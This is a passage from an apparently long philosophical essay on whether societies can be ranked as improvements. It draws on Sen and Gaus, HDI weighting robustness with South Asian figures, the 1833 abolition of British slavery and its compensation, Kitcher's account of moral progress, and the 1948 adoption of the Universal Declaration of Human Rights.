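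A. John Simmons made a similar argument in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), in defence of Rawls. He held that it matters which of two lower peaks is higher only if both are on equally feasible routes to the highest peak, so we have to know roughly where the highest peak is before we can recommend a route. This goes too far, because even if nobody can reach G or people can't agree on where it is, those who would live in B or C still have good reason to care which is better.

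Gaus doesn't conclude that we should set off for G, because we know much more about societies like our own than about distant ones, and so the 100 is much less certain than the 70. *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) summarises his advice as climbing to the top of whatever mountain you are on, because you probably can't see the highest one and couldn't reach it if you did. It adds that Gaus doesn't believe there is a highest one. His argument is therefore at least as much a problem for Simmons as for Sen.

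The table also assumes that everyone agrees on the heights, but Ana and Ben would draw different maps, and a peak on hers might be a valley on his. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) traces the mountains in this debate back to Sen, and objects that Gaus's reliance on them obscures how anyone justifies an ideal.

Sen can reply that his method can also compare distant societies and longer periods. He holds that a full description of an outcome includes how people got there, which allows us to compare whole paths. Suppose each reform takes a decade, and society can either move to B and stay there or head for G. The path to G scores 45, 55, 80 and 100 in the first four decades, a total of 280. Staying at B scores 70 a decade, which also comes to 280. From then on, G scores 30 points more than B each decade, so after a century the totals are 880 for the path to G and 700 for B.

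But society may get stuck at E, which would make its total for the century only 45 + 9 × 55 = 540. Heading for G then has the higher expected total only if the chance of reaching G is more than about 47 per cent.

These calculations don't require G to be perfect, and they would be the same if there were an even better society that nobody had thought of. We need information about the societies we could reach, including some distant ones. But part of the objection remains, because someone has to look far enough ahead to find G, and even a correct ranking of societies isn't enough to work out the order in which to make the reforms.

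Adding up the decades also assumes that gains to later generations can make up for losses to earlier ones. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* raises the question of what we should do if a more just society requires the sacrifice of one generation for those that follow. Someone who thinks such a sacrifice is always wrong would choose B. If both that view and adding up the decades survive scrutiny, the two paths are unranked.

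### When small steps are safe

Step-by-step improvement is safest when there is only one peak. RISD's *Dancing Landscapes* describes how the social scientist Scott Page compares such problems to Mount Fuji, which is roughly a cone, so the way up is clear from anywhere on it. But in the Rocky Mountains, it took people a long time to work out which peak was the highest.

A society will rarely know which kind of landscape it is in, but some reforms are safer than others. A reform tends to be safer if its benefits don't depend much on other institutions. A cure for a disease, for example, would help people in a society with more liberty and in one with more tradition. A reform also tends to be safer if it is easy to undo. If society could go from C to B and back, trying B would delay reaching G by two decades, but society would spend those decades at 70 and 60, which is no worse than today.

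A reform is riskier if it gives someone a reason to block the next one. The move from S to L would give Ana such a reason.

### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) is a good place to look for how many comparisons we could still make if we used Sen's method on real societies. Sen helped the economist Mahbub ul Haq create the index, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by income alone.

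The index covers health, education and income. It measures health by life expectancy at birth. For education, it combines expected schooling, which is how many years a child who starts school now is likely to spend in education, with mean schooling, which is the average number of years that adults aged 25 and over have completed (EdexLive, *India enters high human development category*, 2026). It measures income by national income per person, adjusted for prices.

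UNDP converts each figure to a score between 0 and 1. Life expectancy runs from 20 years to 85, expected schooling from 0 to 18 and mean schooling from 0 to 15, and the education score is the average of the two schooling scores. Income runs from $100 to $75,000 on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling a poor country's income adds as much as doubling a rich one's. UNDP used to take the ordinary average of the three dimensions, but as Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026) notes, it now uses the geometric mean:

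HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The HDI gives its dimensions equal weight. People dispute that choice because no fact about health, education or income determines how much of one is worth how much of another, yet the formula has to set an exchange rate. On the figures in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), one more year of life expectancy raises the HDI by the same amount as about $770 more income per person in Bangladesh, and about $6,300 more in Kuwait. Some of the difference is reasonable, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who is poor. But one could object that a year of life should not count for fewer dollars in Bangladesh than in Kuwait.

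### Three countries under every weighting

We can avoid this dispute by keeping only the comparisons that don't depend on the weights. Suppose an index is a weighted sum of the three scores, with every weight positive. As with Mira's endpoints, one country ranks above another under every weighting exactly when it scores at least as high in every dimension and higher in at least one. If it scored lower in any dimension, a large enough weight on that dimension would put it behind.

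The rule also holds for a weighted geometric mean, because the logarithm of that mean is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for 2025. Press coverage reports them for three South Asian countries: the Tamil news site Battinews (2026) for Sri Lanka, Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026) for India, and Bangladesh Chronicle's *Bangladesh slips one place to 134th on UN Human Development Index* (2026) for Bangladesh. The three dimension scores in the table are calculated from these figures using the scales above.

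| | Sri Lanka | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 77.9 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 12.7 | 13.0 | 11.1 |
| Mean schooling (years) | 10.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Income per person | $13,908 | $10,332 | $9,071 |
| Health score | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.849 |
| Education score | 0.716 | 0.604 | 0.545 |
| Income score | 0.745 | 0.701 | 0.681 |
| Published HDI | 0.779 | 0.700 | 0.681 |

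Sri Lanka has the highest score in all three dimensions, so it ranks first under every weighting. India is ahead of Bangladesh in education and income but behind in health, so their order depends on the weights. In a weighted sum, India ranks higher if health has less than about a third of the weight, and Bangladesh ranks higher if health has more than about three-fifths, whatever the split between education and income. Between those limits, the order also depends on that split. If it is equal, Bangladesh moves ahead once health has about 49 per cent of the weight.

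Even Sri Lanka's lead over India depends on treating education as a single dimension. Indian children can expect slightly more schooling than Sri Lankan children, although Indian adults have had much less. Someone who cared almost entirely about the next generation's schooling could put India first. Sri Lanka is ahead of Bangladesh on all four figures, so that lead doesn't depend on combining the two schooling figures.

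The same test works for one country at two dates, which is closer to the question of whether humanity has improved. Between 2015 and 2025, according to EdexLive, India's life expectancy rose from 69.3 years to 72.5, expected schooling by 0.7 years, mean schooling by 1.6 years, and income per person from $6,419 to $10,332. India has therefore improved on these measures whatever weights we choose, although we can't determine from them whether it is ahead of Bangladesh.

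### Between one set of weights and all of them

Few people think that health should get all the weight, so a test that requires a comparison to hold under every possible weighting may be too strict. *Rank robustness of composite indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) proposes a way to measure how robust a comparison is, and finds that some HDI country rankings hold under any change of weights, while others are quite fragile.

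In a later version, Foster, McGillivray and Seth let the test depend on how much confidence we have in the initial weights. We start with one set, here a third for each dimension, and mix it with any other set, giving the other set a share ε of the mixture. If ε is 0, only the initial weights count, and if it is 1, any weights are allowed. A comparison is robust at a given ε if no mixture with that share reverses it.

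With equal weights, India leads Bangladesh by 0.0125. If health has all the weight, India trails by 0.0415. That is the worst case for India, so its lead is robust as long as

(1 − ε) × 0.0125 > ε × 0.0415

which is true until ε reaches about 0.23. Sri Lanka's lead over either country is still robust when ε is 1.

The paper links this to partial comparability, an idea Sen developed in social choice theory. We assume that we can compare different people's gains roughly, rather than exactly or not at all. In the earlier example with Ana and Ben, H had the highest weighted sum whenever Ana's weight was between one-third and two-thirds. If we can't name the right weight but are confident that it is between 0.4 and 0.6, H is better than both L and T, although the Pareto relation couldn't rank H against either. So a rough agreement about weights can settle some disputes on the frontier, but Ben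 would have to accept that his weight is no more than 0.6.

### How many comparisons survive

The share of country pairs that keep their order under all weightings depends on how closely the dimensions are correlated. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, relate this share to Kendall's tau, which for any two dimensions is the share of country pairs that the two rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

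With three dimensions and no ties, the relation is simple. If all three rank a pair of countries the same way, then any two of them agree. If they don't, one of the three possible pairings of dimensions agrees and the other two disagree, which averages −1/3. Let *s* be the share of country pairs on which all three agree, and τ the average of the three taus. Then τ = *s* − (1 − *s*)/3, and so

*s* = (1 + 3τ)/4

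If the dimensions were unrelated, τ would be 0 and only a quarter of the pairs would keep their order under all weightings. The share would be 70 per cent at a τ of 0.6 and 100 per cent at a τ of 1. If τ were 1, however, any one dimension would give the same ranking as all three, so there would be little reason to measure the others.

Countries with similar totals are much harder to rank. The 16 countries from Argentina (47th) to Costa Rica (62nd) in UNDP's 2025 report make 120 pairs. Only four of these pairs have one country ahead in all three of health, education and income: Oman leads Panama, Uruguay leads Antigua and Barbuda, Bulgaria leads Kazakhstan, and Seychelles leads Saint Kitts and Nevis. The order of the other 116 pairs depends on how the three dimensions are weighted, although the published table gives nearly all of them a definite order.

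When countries are further apart in the ranking, the higher one is often ahead in all three dimensions. Fifteen of the same 16 countries are ahead of India in all three, even if we compare their figures for 2023 with India's for 2025. The exception is Saint Kitts and Nevis, where life expectancy was 72.1 years. So the weights greatly affect whether a country ranks 50th or 60th, but they have much less effect on whether it ranks near the top or near the bottom.

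A more recent test suggests that judgements of progress over time can be fragile too. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, applied alternative weights to the improvements that the HDI showed for countries between 1980 and 2013, and found that more than two-thirds were not robust. More of the improvements would have been robust if they had allowed a narrower set of weights.

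### What the dimensions leave out

All of these comparisons take the three dimensions as given. Leaving something out of the index is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and testing the other weights won't reveal the effect of the omission. Our World in Data points out that the HDI doesn't reflect inequality, poverty, human security or empowerment.

Accounting for inequality alone changes the scores a lot. UNDP also publishes a version of the index that falls as health, education and income become more unequal. In that version, India scores 0.490 instead of 0.700 and Bangladesh 0.487 instead of 0.681, so the gap shrinks from 0.019 to 0.003.

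Because the HDI uses national averages, a country can also improve in every dimension while some of its people become worse off. An improvement under every weighting therefore need not be a Pareto improvement. The world's HDI rose slightly in 2025, by 0.001, but Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) reports that the number of people in multidimensional poverty, which counts several kinds of deprivation, rose for the first time since measurement began in 2010.

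UNDP's 2026 report introduced the Nature Relationship Index, which assesses whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. Countries with low HDIs average 0.62 on it and those with very high HDIs average 0.61, while Xinhua reports that countries with medium HDIs score lowest. If the index were added to the HDI as a fourth dimension, many poor countries would lead rich ones in it, and some pairs of countries whose order is now the same under every weighting would have an order that depends on the weights. Bangladesh scores 0.54 on the index and India 0.471, so Bangladesh would lead India in two of the four dimensions.

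Adding a dimension to an index, like adding a viewpoint to the intersection ordering, can only remove agreed comparisons, unless it settles a tie. An index with few dimensions therefore tends to show more agreement than there is. Ana would want to add liberty, Ben tradition, and Dov the treatment of animals. The HDI measures none of these, but it ranks Sri Lanka above Bangladesh under every weighting of the dimensions it includes.

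## The abolition of slavery as a test of improvement

The HDI has no dimension for liberty, so ending slavery would raise a country's score only through its effects on health, schooling and income. Most people would call abolition an improvement whatever it did to those figures. That makes it a useful test, because few of us would accept a standard of improvement that can't rank a world without slavery above the same world with it.

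### What the owners received

In August 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. India was one of the exceptions, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*. Anson and Bennett (2022) explain in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* that the law emancipated more than 800,000 people, and that the compromise that secured it included £20 million for slaveholders. That is about £25 for each person freed. The Tax Justice Network (2020) puts the £20 million at 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual income and says the freed people received nothing.

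About 46,000 people claimed a share. History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-Ownership* gives the example of Dorothy Little, a seventy-year-old widow in Bristol, who received £297 for 13 people in Jamaica.

Those 13 people did not become free at once. In the preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, published in the Irish Statute Book, Parliament promised compensation to the "Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves" and let them keep those services for a few more years. Everyone aged six or over became an "apprenticed labourer". Field workers had to work up to 45 hours a week for their former owners without pay. An apprentice could leave early, even if the owner objected, by paying him the appraised value of the remaining work. The system lasted until 1838.

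Even with compensation for slave owners, abolition was not a Pareto improvement. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* includes a complaint from the president of St Vincent's governing council, who thought the payment too small to cover mortgaged estates and the future cost of employing labourers. A larger payment might have satisfied him, but someone would have had to fund it. According to Liberty Fund (2015), John Stuart Mill thought it fitting to compensate the owners, while Thomas Carlyle would rather have kept slavery than make British taxpayers pay to end it.

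### Whose losses count as losses

Some people preferred slavery, so the Pareto relation, applied to the preferences people had at the time, does not rank slavery against abolition. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* argues more generally that we must be agnostic about whether a change with losers is good. The same applies to bringing slavery back, which would also have had losers. The test becomes biased towards the status quo when people keep whatever arrangement they have until a change passes it, which would have blocked abolition in 1830 and the return of slavery in 1840.

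Some legal theorists think the problem is worse still. If the time and expense of bargaining limit what is feasible, people will already have made every change that harms nobody and is worth the trouble. Every society is then on its Pareto frontier, and a rule against creating losers would forbid all further reform.

Economists have tried to escape the veto by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. White (2008), in *Can Economics Rank Slavery Against Free Labor In Terms of Efficiency?*, argues that tests of efficiency can't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on who holds the rights at the start. Suppose a planter would not free a woman, Grace, for less than £50. She owns nothing, and the most she could promise him out of her future wages is £30, partly because he can force her to work longer hours than she would choose as a free woman.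 She can't compensate him, so freeing her fails the test. Now suppose Grace starts out free. She would not sell herself to the planter for any sum he could offer, so enslaving her fails the test too. Their wishes are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether Grace owns herself at the start.

Glick and Lozada argue that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement favours the wealthy, partly because many of these definitions depend on who already owns what. Slavery is the extreme case, since the people who would have to bid for their freedom are themselves the property. Measuring output instead doesn't help. Econlib reports that economic historians now agree that slavery in the American South slightly increased production of cotton and other goods, although it may still have reduced total welfare. It also warns that treating a slaveholder's gain as equal to a slave's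 loss biases the calculation in favour of slavery.

We could choose a different baseline, on which everyone owns themselves. The planter then loses only something he had no right to, and the £20 million went to the wrong people. This is surely the better baseline, but we can't derive it from the Pareto relation. Choosing it requires a view about what people are entitled to, and the planters held a different one. White also concludes that only explicitly ethical criteria can rank the two baselines.

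### What slaveholders would have wanted on reflection

Perhaps the mistake was to use slaveholders' actual preferences. Defenders of CEV expect nearly everyone to reject slavery after reflection, and if they are right about slaveholders too, slaveholders would no longer veto abolition.

They may be right about owners who relied on errors of fact. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell tell the history this way in *A Better Ape* (2022). According to Testini's summary in *Progresso morale ed evoluzione* (2024), former slaves, preachers and activists described the horrors of slavery to people who had known little about them. Their testimony also undermined the belief that Africans were inferior and unable to govern themselves. Enough people then saw that the moral rules they already accepted also applied to slaves.

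Testini thinks this fits America better than Britain. Racist ideology slowed abolition in the United States, but historians doubt that it mattered much in the British Parliament, where slavery's defenders relied mainly on economic necessity and admitted that the practice was morally troubling. If the historians are right, correcting the defenders' beliefs about Africans would not have refuted their main argument. Some of that argument was factual, since it included predictions about what would happen to the sugar trade, but some of it was self-interest.

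The planters' lobby came close to admitting this. History Workshop quotes an 1823 resolution by the Society of West India Planters and Merchants, which declared that "Whatever the abstract Right of the Slave to his freedom", it could not affect the master's title to compensation. No discovery about the abilities of slaves would refute that position. It includes a claim about fairness, because the owners had bought their slaves legally and the widows and annuitants who lived off the estates had not designed the system. But that claim is about who should bear the cost of abolition, and an owner could insist on it while agreeing that the slaves should go free.

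Other interests in slavery were social rather than financial. Secessionists in the American South warned white people who owned no slaves that emancipation would take away the privileges of their caste. Someone who believes he is superior might lose that belief on reflection, but someone who simply enjoys having people beneath him has made no error about them that we could correct.

Historians could estimate how many owners were of each kind partly by looking at what owners did when they lost an argument. If a man gave up the claim that slaves were contented and promptly found another reason for keeping them, the claim was probably not why he kept them. Historians could also compare owners who had the same amount of money at stake but different knowledge of slavery. A planter who lived on his estate saw much more of it than Dorothy Little did from Bristol. If ignorance kept owners from opposing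 slavery, those who lived on their estates should have turned against it first. If financial interest did, the owners with the most to lose should have held out longest, wherever they lived. Historians could start with the compensation records, which give the owners' names and what they received. Researchers have traced which of these owners sat in Parliament or wrote books about the West Indies.

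None of this would directly show an idealised preference. A resident planter saw the facts every day but had a strong motive not to think about them, so his failure to change his mind is only weak evidence about what he would have thought with a clear head.

The answer also depends on the theory of idealisation. On Lewis's account, the owner would have to imagine his slaves' lives fully and accurately, which might horrify him or leave him unmoved, because someone can know exactly what another person suffers and not care. Yudkowsky's condition that people be more as they wished they were would change an owner who wanted to be just and was ashamed of his greed, but not one who was content to be greedy. On Smith's account, if fully rational people didn't all agree, nobody had a reason to abolish slavery. This is a good reason to doubt his requirement that they agree.

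### If a few owners still object

Reflection might well not convert every owner. Even if it converted 999 in every thousand of the 46,000 claimants, 46 would still object.

The agreement answer leaves slavery and abolition unranked whether there are 46 dissenters or 46,000. Its defenders could settle for the agreement of nearly everyone, though this could produce cycles over a long series of changes, or they could exclude the 46 as inadmissible. Sen's method gives them a principled way to do that because it counts reasons rather than persons, and "I would lose my income" doesn't become a reason for enslaving Grace just because an owner still feels it after reflection.

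The weighing answer easily counts abolition as an improvement. Leaving taxpayers aside, each objector's loss would have to outweigh the gains of more than 17,000 people for abolition to be a loss overall. But it condemns slavery only because the slaves' losses outweigh other people's gains, which is an odd reason. If one slave served a million people and each gained a little, their gains might outweigh the slave's loss, and most of us don't think that would make slavery right.

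A vote has a similar weakness. Parliament gave the enslaved no say, and a vote that included them would have ended slavery in the colonies by a huge margin. But it would have done so because they outnumbered their owners, and a majority could use the same procedure to enslave a minority. The procedural answer therefore requires more than a majority vote.

The sceptic can say that abolition was better by Grace's standards and worse by the planter's. He can support it, and even fight for it, but he can't say that humanity improved when it happened. If he finds that hard to accept, he could base a claim of improvement on the agreement of 800,000 freed people and nearly all the owners, provided he can explain why the remaining 46 owners don't matter.

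### Progress from a problem

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher develops his idea of "progress from", in which a society advances by overcoming problems. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he rejects the view that moral progress means discovering truths that exist independently of our minds. He thinks that our ancestors invented morality as a "social technology" because their sympathy for one another was limited, and that people can keep improving it without a fixed goal. Testini reports that Kitcher compares this to a student pianist's progress, which doesn't require an Ideal Pianist for her to resemble.

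In *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, Kellogg (2022) explains that the method starts when somebody resents that accepted morality permits a situation, which opens that situation to question. Whether it really is a problem, and what would solve it, depends on what people would conclude in the ideal conversation described earlier. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations.

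This last condition resembles the path-based ordering for Mira, who had to reach a preference and never abandon it. The condition lets us judge parts of the 1833 Act separately. It is hard to imagine people restoring slavery after a conversation that included the freed people, so the ban probably qualifies as an improvement. The apprenticeship system does not, since nobody would expect the apprentices to endorse it for long, and it lasted four years. Nobody can hold an endless series of conversations, so any claim of progress is a forecast of how later conversations would turn out.

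Testini explains that Kitcher needs only some comparisons between societies to be decidable. Sometimes the gain in one value plainly exceeds the loss in another, but if people become freer while families become less close, we may be unable to say whether the change was an improvement. Kitcher's account therefore yields a partial ordering too, although the comparisons come from hypothetical conversations and not from people's existing rankings.

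### Who decides what counts as a problem

The planters of St Vincent also complained. One owner asked whether it was just that "the unfortunate proprietor should be the only sufferer". If resentment is enough to put a situation in question, abolition was as open to question as slavery, and the judgement between them depends on the conversation that follows.

Amia Srinivasan, whose comments appear in Kitcher's book, objects that the rules of this conversation already contain the moral conclusion. Participants must treat one another with deep respect, which means accepting that they are moral equals. A planter who accepts that about his slaves has more or less conceded that slavery is wrong. Kitcher replies, in Testini's account, that the rules only continue the original function of morality, which was to make people more responsive to one another. Testini objects that morality has probably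 acquired other functions since, and may now also serve to divide people. Kitcher also can't easily appeal to the fact that responsiveness helped groups survive, since we can ask whether it would be good for an aggressive slaveholding society to survive.

Srinivasan seems right that Kitcher's method assumes equality. This matters if Kitcher wants to define progress without moral assumptions, but it matters less if he only wants a method for people who already accept that everyone counts.

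Another difficulty is that the worst-treated people may not complain. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines what Kitcher calls false consciousness, in which people accept that certain ways of life are not for them. If women don't protest against their position, even sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher proposes that societies regularly review such restrictions, whether or not anyone objects. But somebody must choose which restrictions to review, and reviewers who have absorbed the same assumptions might overlook the worst ones.

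Kellogg adds that conflict changes the definition of the problem. In his example, Americans first argued about assisted dying as a choice between suicide and homicide. After Dr Jack Kevorkian was convicted in 1999, the debate gradually came to include other considerations, and laws in some places now permit assisted dying under special conditions. People at the start and end of that process might not agree about which problem they had solved. *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, by Fuerstein, makes a broader argument about John Dewey, the philosopher on whom Kitcher draws. It argues that Dewey's problem-based view of progress depends on core liberal principles, and suggests that the idea of progress itself may depend on them too. Ben could then say that the method favoured Ana's view from the beginning.

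Srinivasan also calls the history of much moral progress a "history of power", in which the oppressed eventually seized some of it. Kitcher concedes that violent struggles were central to how his examples came about, but hopes that better methods would make violence less necessary. Testini replies that there are options between sympathetic conversation and revolution, such as boycotts and civil disobedience. He cites Elizabeth Anderson's argument that the powerful won't listen until they lose the ability to impose their wishes. British abolition supports this argument, because many people seem to have known that slavery was wrong before the campaign against it began, yet went on tolerating it.

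This is a serious objection to Kitcher's account as a guide to reform. But seizing power doesn't make a change good, since slaveholders seized power too, so the objection has less bearing on whether abolition was an improvement.

### Judging by the values that won

Kitcher arrives at his method by studying what abolition, the emancipation of women and the acceptance of same-sex relationships had in common. He chose these examples because he already thought they were progress, having been raised in a society where the abolitionists had won. The fact that abolition counts as progress under his method is therefore not independent support for it.

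Values that changed at random could also look like progress to whoever came last. Suppose that a society's attachment to tradition, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 8, 6, 7, 4 and 3 in five successive centuries. Someone in the fifth century, who thinks 3 is right, would judge the earlier centuries wrong by 5, 3, 4 and 1 points. To them, people seem to have been approaching the truth, apart from one lapse. Someone from the first century would see the same figures as a decline. Even a steady worldwide trend in values would not show which of them was right.

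The researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks people from the past could reasonably find fault with us. They might ask why we rarely see our second cousins, and why we gossip about celebrities instead of talking to our neighbours. They might grant that our courts are fairer than private revenge and still despise us for letting officials defend our honour. Armstrong doubts that changes like these have a direction. Cultures differ in how they balance pride with humility, or honesty with tact, and our balance may simply have changed.

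He thinks the end of slavery is different, because it benefited people whom others had treated badly. We don't need modern values to see this, because almost anyone in history would have agreed that a particular slave would be better off free, if nobody else lost by it. Those who defended slavery mostly claimed either that some people were better off as slaves, which was almost always false, or that others gained enough to justify it. A woman who was a slave in 1830 and free in 1840 could also compare the two conditions by her own standards.

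The freed woman's testimony is good evidence that abolition was better for her, but it doesn't show that abolition was better overall, because her former owner might testify that his life had got worse. One critic asked Armstrong why a slaveholder's preference for his own race or class was any less fundamental than a love of extended family. Armstrong answered that someone who values family life can want it for other families as well, and that he saw no equivalent for slavery. The difference is real, because not everyone could be a master in the way that everyone could have close cousins. It gives the woman's complaint a standing that the owner's lacks, at least for anyone who thinks a way of life should be open to all the people it affects.

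Some of the changes Armstrong calls drift may also have been improvements in context. Testini discusses societies without a central authority, where letting an insult pass invites attack and a reputation for violence offers protection. Giving up honour there could leave everyone less safe. Once there are courts, the same change might be good for nearly everyone, including people who would miss the old code. As with the reforms to employment law, we may have to judge the introduction of courts and the loss of honour together.

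### Comparing 1800 with 2000

The freed woman could compare 1830 with 1840 because she was alive in both years, but nobody was alive in both 1800 and 2000. We therefore can't ask whether each person gained between those years. A test that requires nobody to lose would have nobody to apply to, so its result would be arbitrary.

Even if everyone alive in both 1800 and 1801 was better off in 1801, and so on for each later pair of consecutive years up to 2000, it doesn't follow that 2000 was better than 1800. Suppose people start life with a score of 0, gain one point a year and die at 60, with births replacing deaths. Every survivor is better off each year than the year before, yet after two centuries the society has the same spread of scores as at the start. The year-by-year comparisons leave out newborns, who start at 0.

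We could instead compare the two worlds by people's idealised preferences about them. Someone from 1800 can have a view about a world she will never live in, just as we have views about 1800. This would keep the intersection ordering and let both populations count as viewpoints. But people may favour a world because they exist in it. If Britain had abolished slavery a century earlier, different couples would have met, and hardly anyone alive today would have been born. A person might wish that slavery had ended sooner and also be glad to exist. To keep that gladness from counting in slavery's favour, we would have to ask people to rank the worlds without regard to whether they exist in them.

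Another replacement is to compare positions, regardless of who occupies them. This means ranking the people in each world from worst off to best off, then comparing the worst off in one world with the worst off in the other, the next with the next, and so on. In the following example, each world has four positions.

| | Worst off | Second | Third | Best off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With slavery | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
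| Without slavery | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Three positions are better without slavery, but the top one is worse, so the owner's loss would still prevent us from ranking the two worlds under a rule that required every position to improve. We can rank them if we make the fairly weak assumption that a point for someone worse off matters at least as much as a point for someone better off. The three points gained at the bottom then make up for the three lost at the top, and the gains in the middle put the world without slavery ahead. Any weights that satisfy the assumption give this result, so we don't have to agree on exact ones. We do have to compare how well off different people are, which the Pareto relation does not require.

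The population also grew, from about a billion people in 1800 to six billion in 2000. We could compare the two populations by tenths, starting with the worst-off tenth in each year. This method treats a world as no better or worse for having six times as many people with the same spread of lives. Someone who thinks that more good lives make a better world would reject it.

Comparing two histories is also different from comparing two dates. In *The Shape of History*, Masny imagines one history that begins in hardship and ends in flourishing, and another with the same periods in reverse. Even if the same people exist in both, with the same levels of well-being at different times, many of us think the improving history is better. Masny agrees that it usually is, but only where the order affects whether people pass on and sustain valuable things, such as traditions or relations of equality. If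 each generation vanished before the next was born, and only the weather made some better off than others, he would call the two histories equally good. On his view, it can matter that freedom came after slavery, because later generations could inherit the equality that earlier ones had won.

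## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and agreement without shared reasons

In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery against the wishes of many slaveholders. In December 1948 the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose fourth article forbids slavery everywhere, and no government voted against it. The governments that voted for it ruled Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists. If those governments really agreed on its thirty articles, people can share a view of what would make the world better without sharing any reasons for it.

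### A survey that the drafters ignored

The best-known story about this agreement starts with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its first director-general, Julian Huxley, wanted to help create a single world culture, and he thought a declaration of rights needed a philosophical basis. The anthropologist Mark Goodale tells the story in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April 1947, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to thinkers and institutions. About sixty replied, including Gandhi. A committee of experts wrote a report on the replies and sent it to the Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration under Eleanor Roosevelt. Most of the commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey. The commission voted eight to four, with one abstention, not to circulate the report or use it in the drafting.

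The most famous line in the story comes from the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's published selection of the replies. According to the Catholic Herald, he recalled in *Man and the State* (1951) that people with very opposed ideologies had drafted a list of rights together and had explained, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why". He had made the same point to a UNESCO conference in 1947. A Christian and a rationalist can both accept a democratic charter, although each thinks the other's grounds for it are false. Maritain thought the grounds mattered and was sure that only his own were true, but he thought nobody was entitled to make others accept their grounds as a condition of working together.

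The survey found much less agreement than this suggests. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale finds that only seven of the 57 essays (12 per cent) clearly supported the form and structure of what became the Declaration, and Americans wrote six of those seven. Only one woman, the English prison reformer Margery Fry, sent a reply. The largest group of respondents were socialists, communists and social democrats who challenged the whole idea of human rights, and three of them sat on UNESCO's committee. Others thought a declaration should start from duties.

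Goodale is also unimpressed by the two Indian essays that scholars have cited as evidence of worldwide support. Huxley had asked for them to broaden the survey, and Goodale thinks they show only that a Muslim or a Hindu can hold a conventional liberal view. This seems a little unfair to S. V. Puntambekar, the political scientist who wrote one of them, because he insisted on virtues as well as freedoms, which few liberals would have done. He took from Manu and Buddha five freedoms, from violence, want, exploitation, dishonour, and early death or disease, and paired them with five virtues such as compassion, because he thought freedoms without virtues led to chaos.

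UNESCO printed thirty of the replies in 1949, and for decades scholars knew only those. Goodale later found 22 more in the archives. The survey could not have proved that the principles of human rights were present in every culture, even if all 57 respondents had agreed, because UNESCO had chosen whom to ask. Yet in 2005 a political theorist assured Goodale that it had proved this. The survey's weakness doesn't show that the Declaration lacked support, because diplomats wrote the Declaration without using the survey.

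### Forty-eight votes and eight abstentions

One committee of the General Assembly held 81 meetings on the draft Declaration in the autumn of 1948 and discussed 168 amendments, according to the UN Library Geneva. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) shows 48 votes in favour, none against, eight abstentions and two members not voting.

Schlager Group's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* calls the adoption unanimous, but lists Saudi Arabia, South Africa, the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Yugoslavia as abstaining. The vote was unanimous only under the looser definition of a Pareto improvement, since nobody voted against the Declaration. Even calling it unanimous in that sense is generous, because an abstention can be a polite objection. South Africa's government was introducing apartheid, which the Declaration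 plainly condemned. Slavery was still legal in Saudi Arabia, although its delegates objected mainly to the articles on religion and marriage.

The 48 votes are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Governments cast them, and most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no government of its own to vote. Each government voted on the whole text, so one that disliked two articles could still prefer all thirty to none. A yes vote also committed a government to little, because the Declaration was not a treaty. New Zealand's delegation told the UN General Assembly (1948) that the UN would not have met its obligations until it also adopted a covenant and effective ways to implement it, but the UN did not adopt the covenants until 1966.

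### The anthropologists' objection

In a statement he sent to UNESCO in 1947, the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings and not just state the values of Western Europe and America. European powers had long justified ruling other peoples by calling them backward, and slave owners had written some of the noblest American documents about liberty. Herskovits proposed that people are free only when they live as their own society defines freedom, and that the declaration should include a right to live by one's own traditions.

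The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that Herskovits wrote his statement in a personal capacity. But the association's journal published it in December 1947, and people came to treat it as the association's position.

Herskovits was reasonable to suspect a text written mainly by the powerful, but his remedy fails in the case of slavery. If people are free when they live as their society defines freedom, and a society reserves freedom for masters, its slaves have no grounds for complaint. Herskovits hoped that where a political system was oppressive, one could appeal to the people's underlying values against it, but this works only if those values condemn the oppression. The right he proposed, to live by one's own traditions, is also a universal standard, and it serves Ben better than someone who wants to leave Ben's village.

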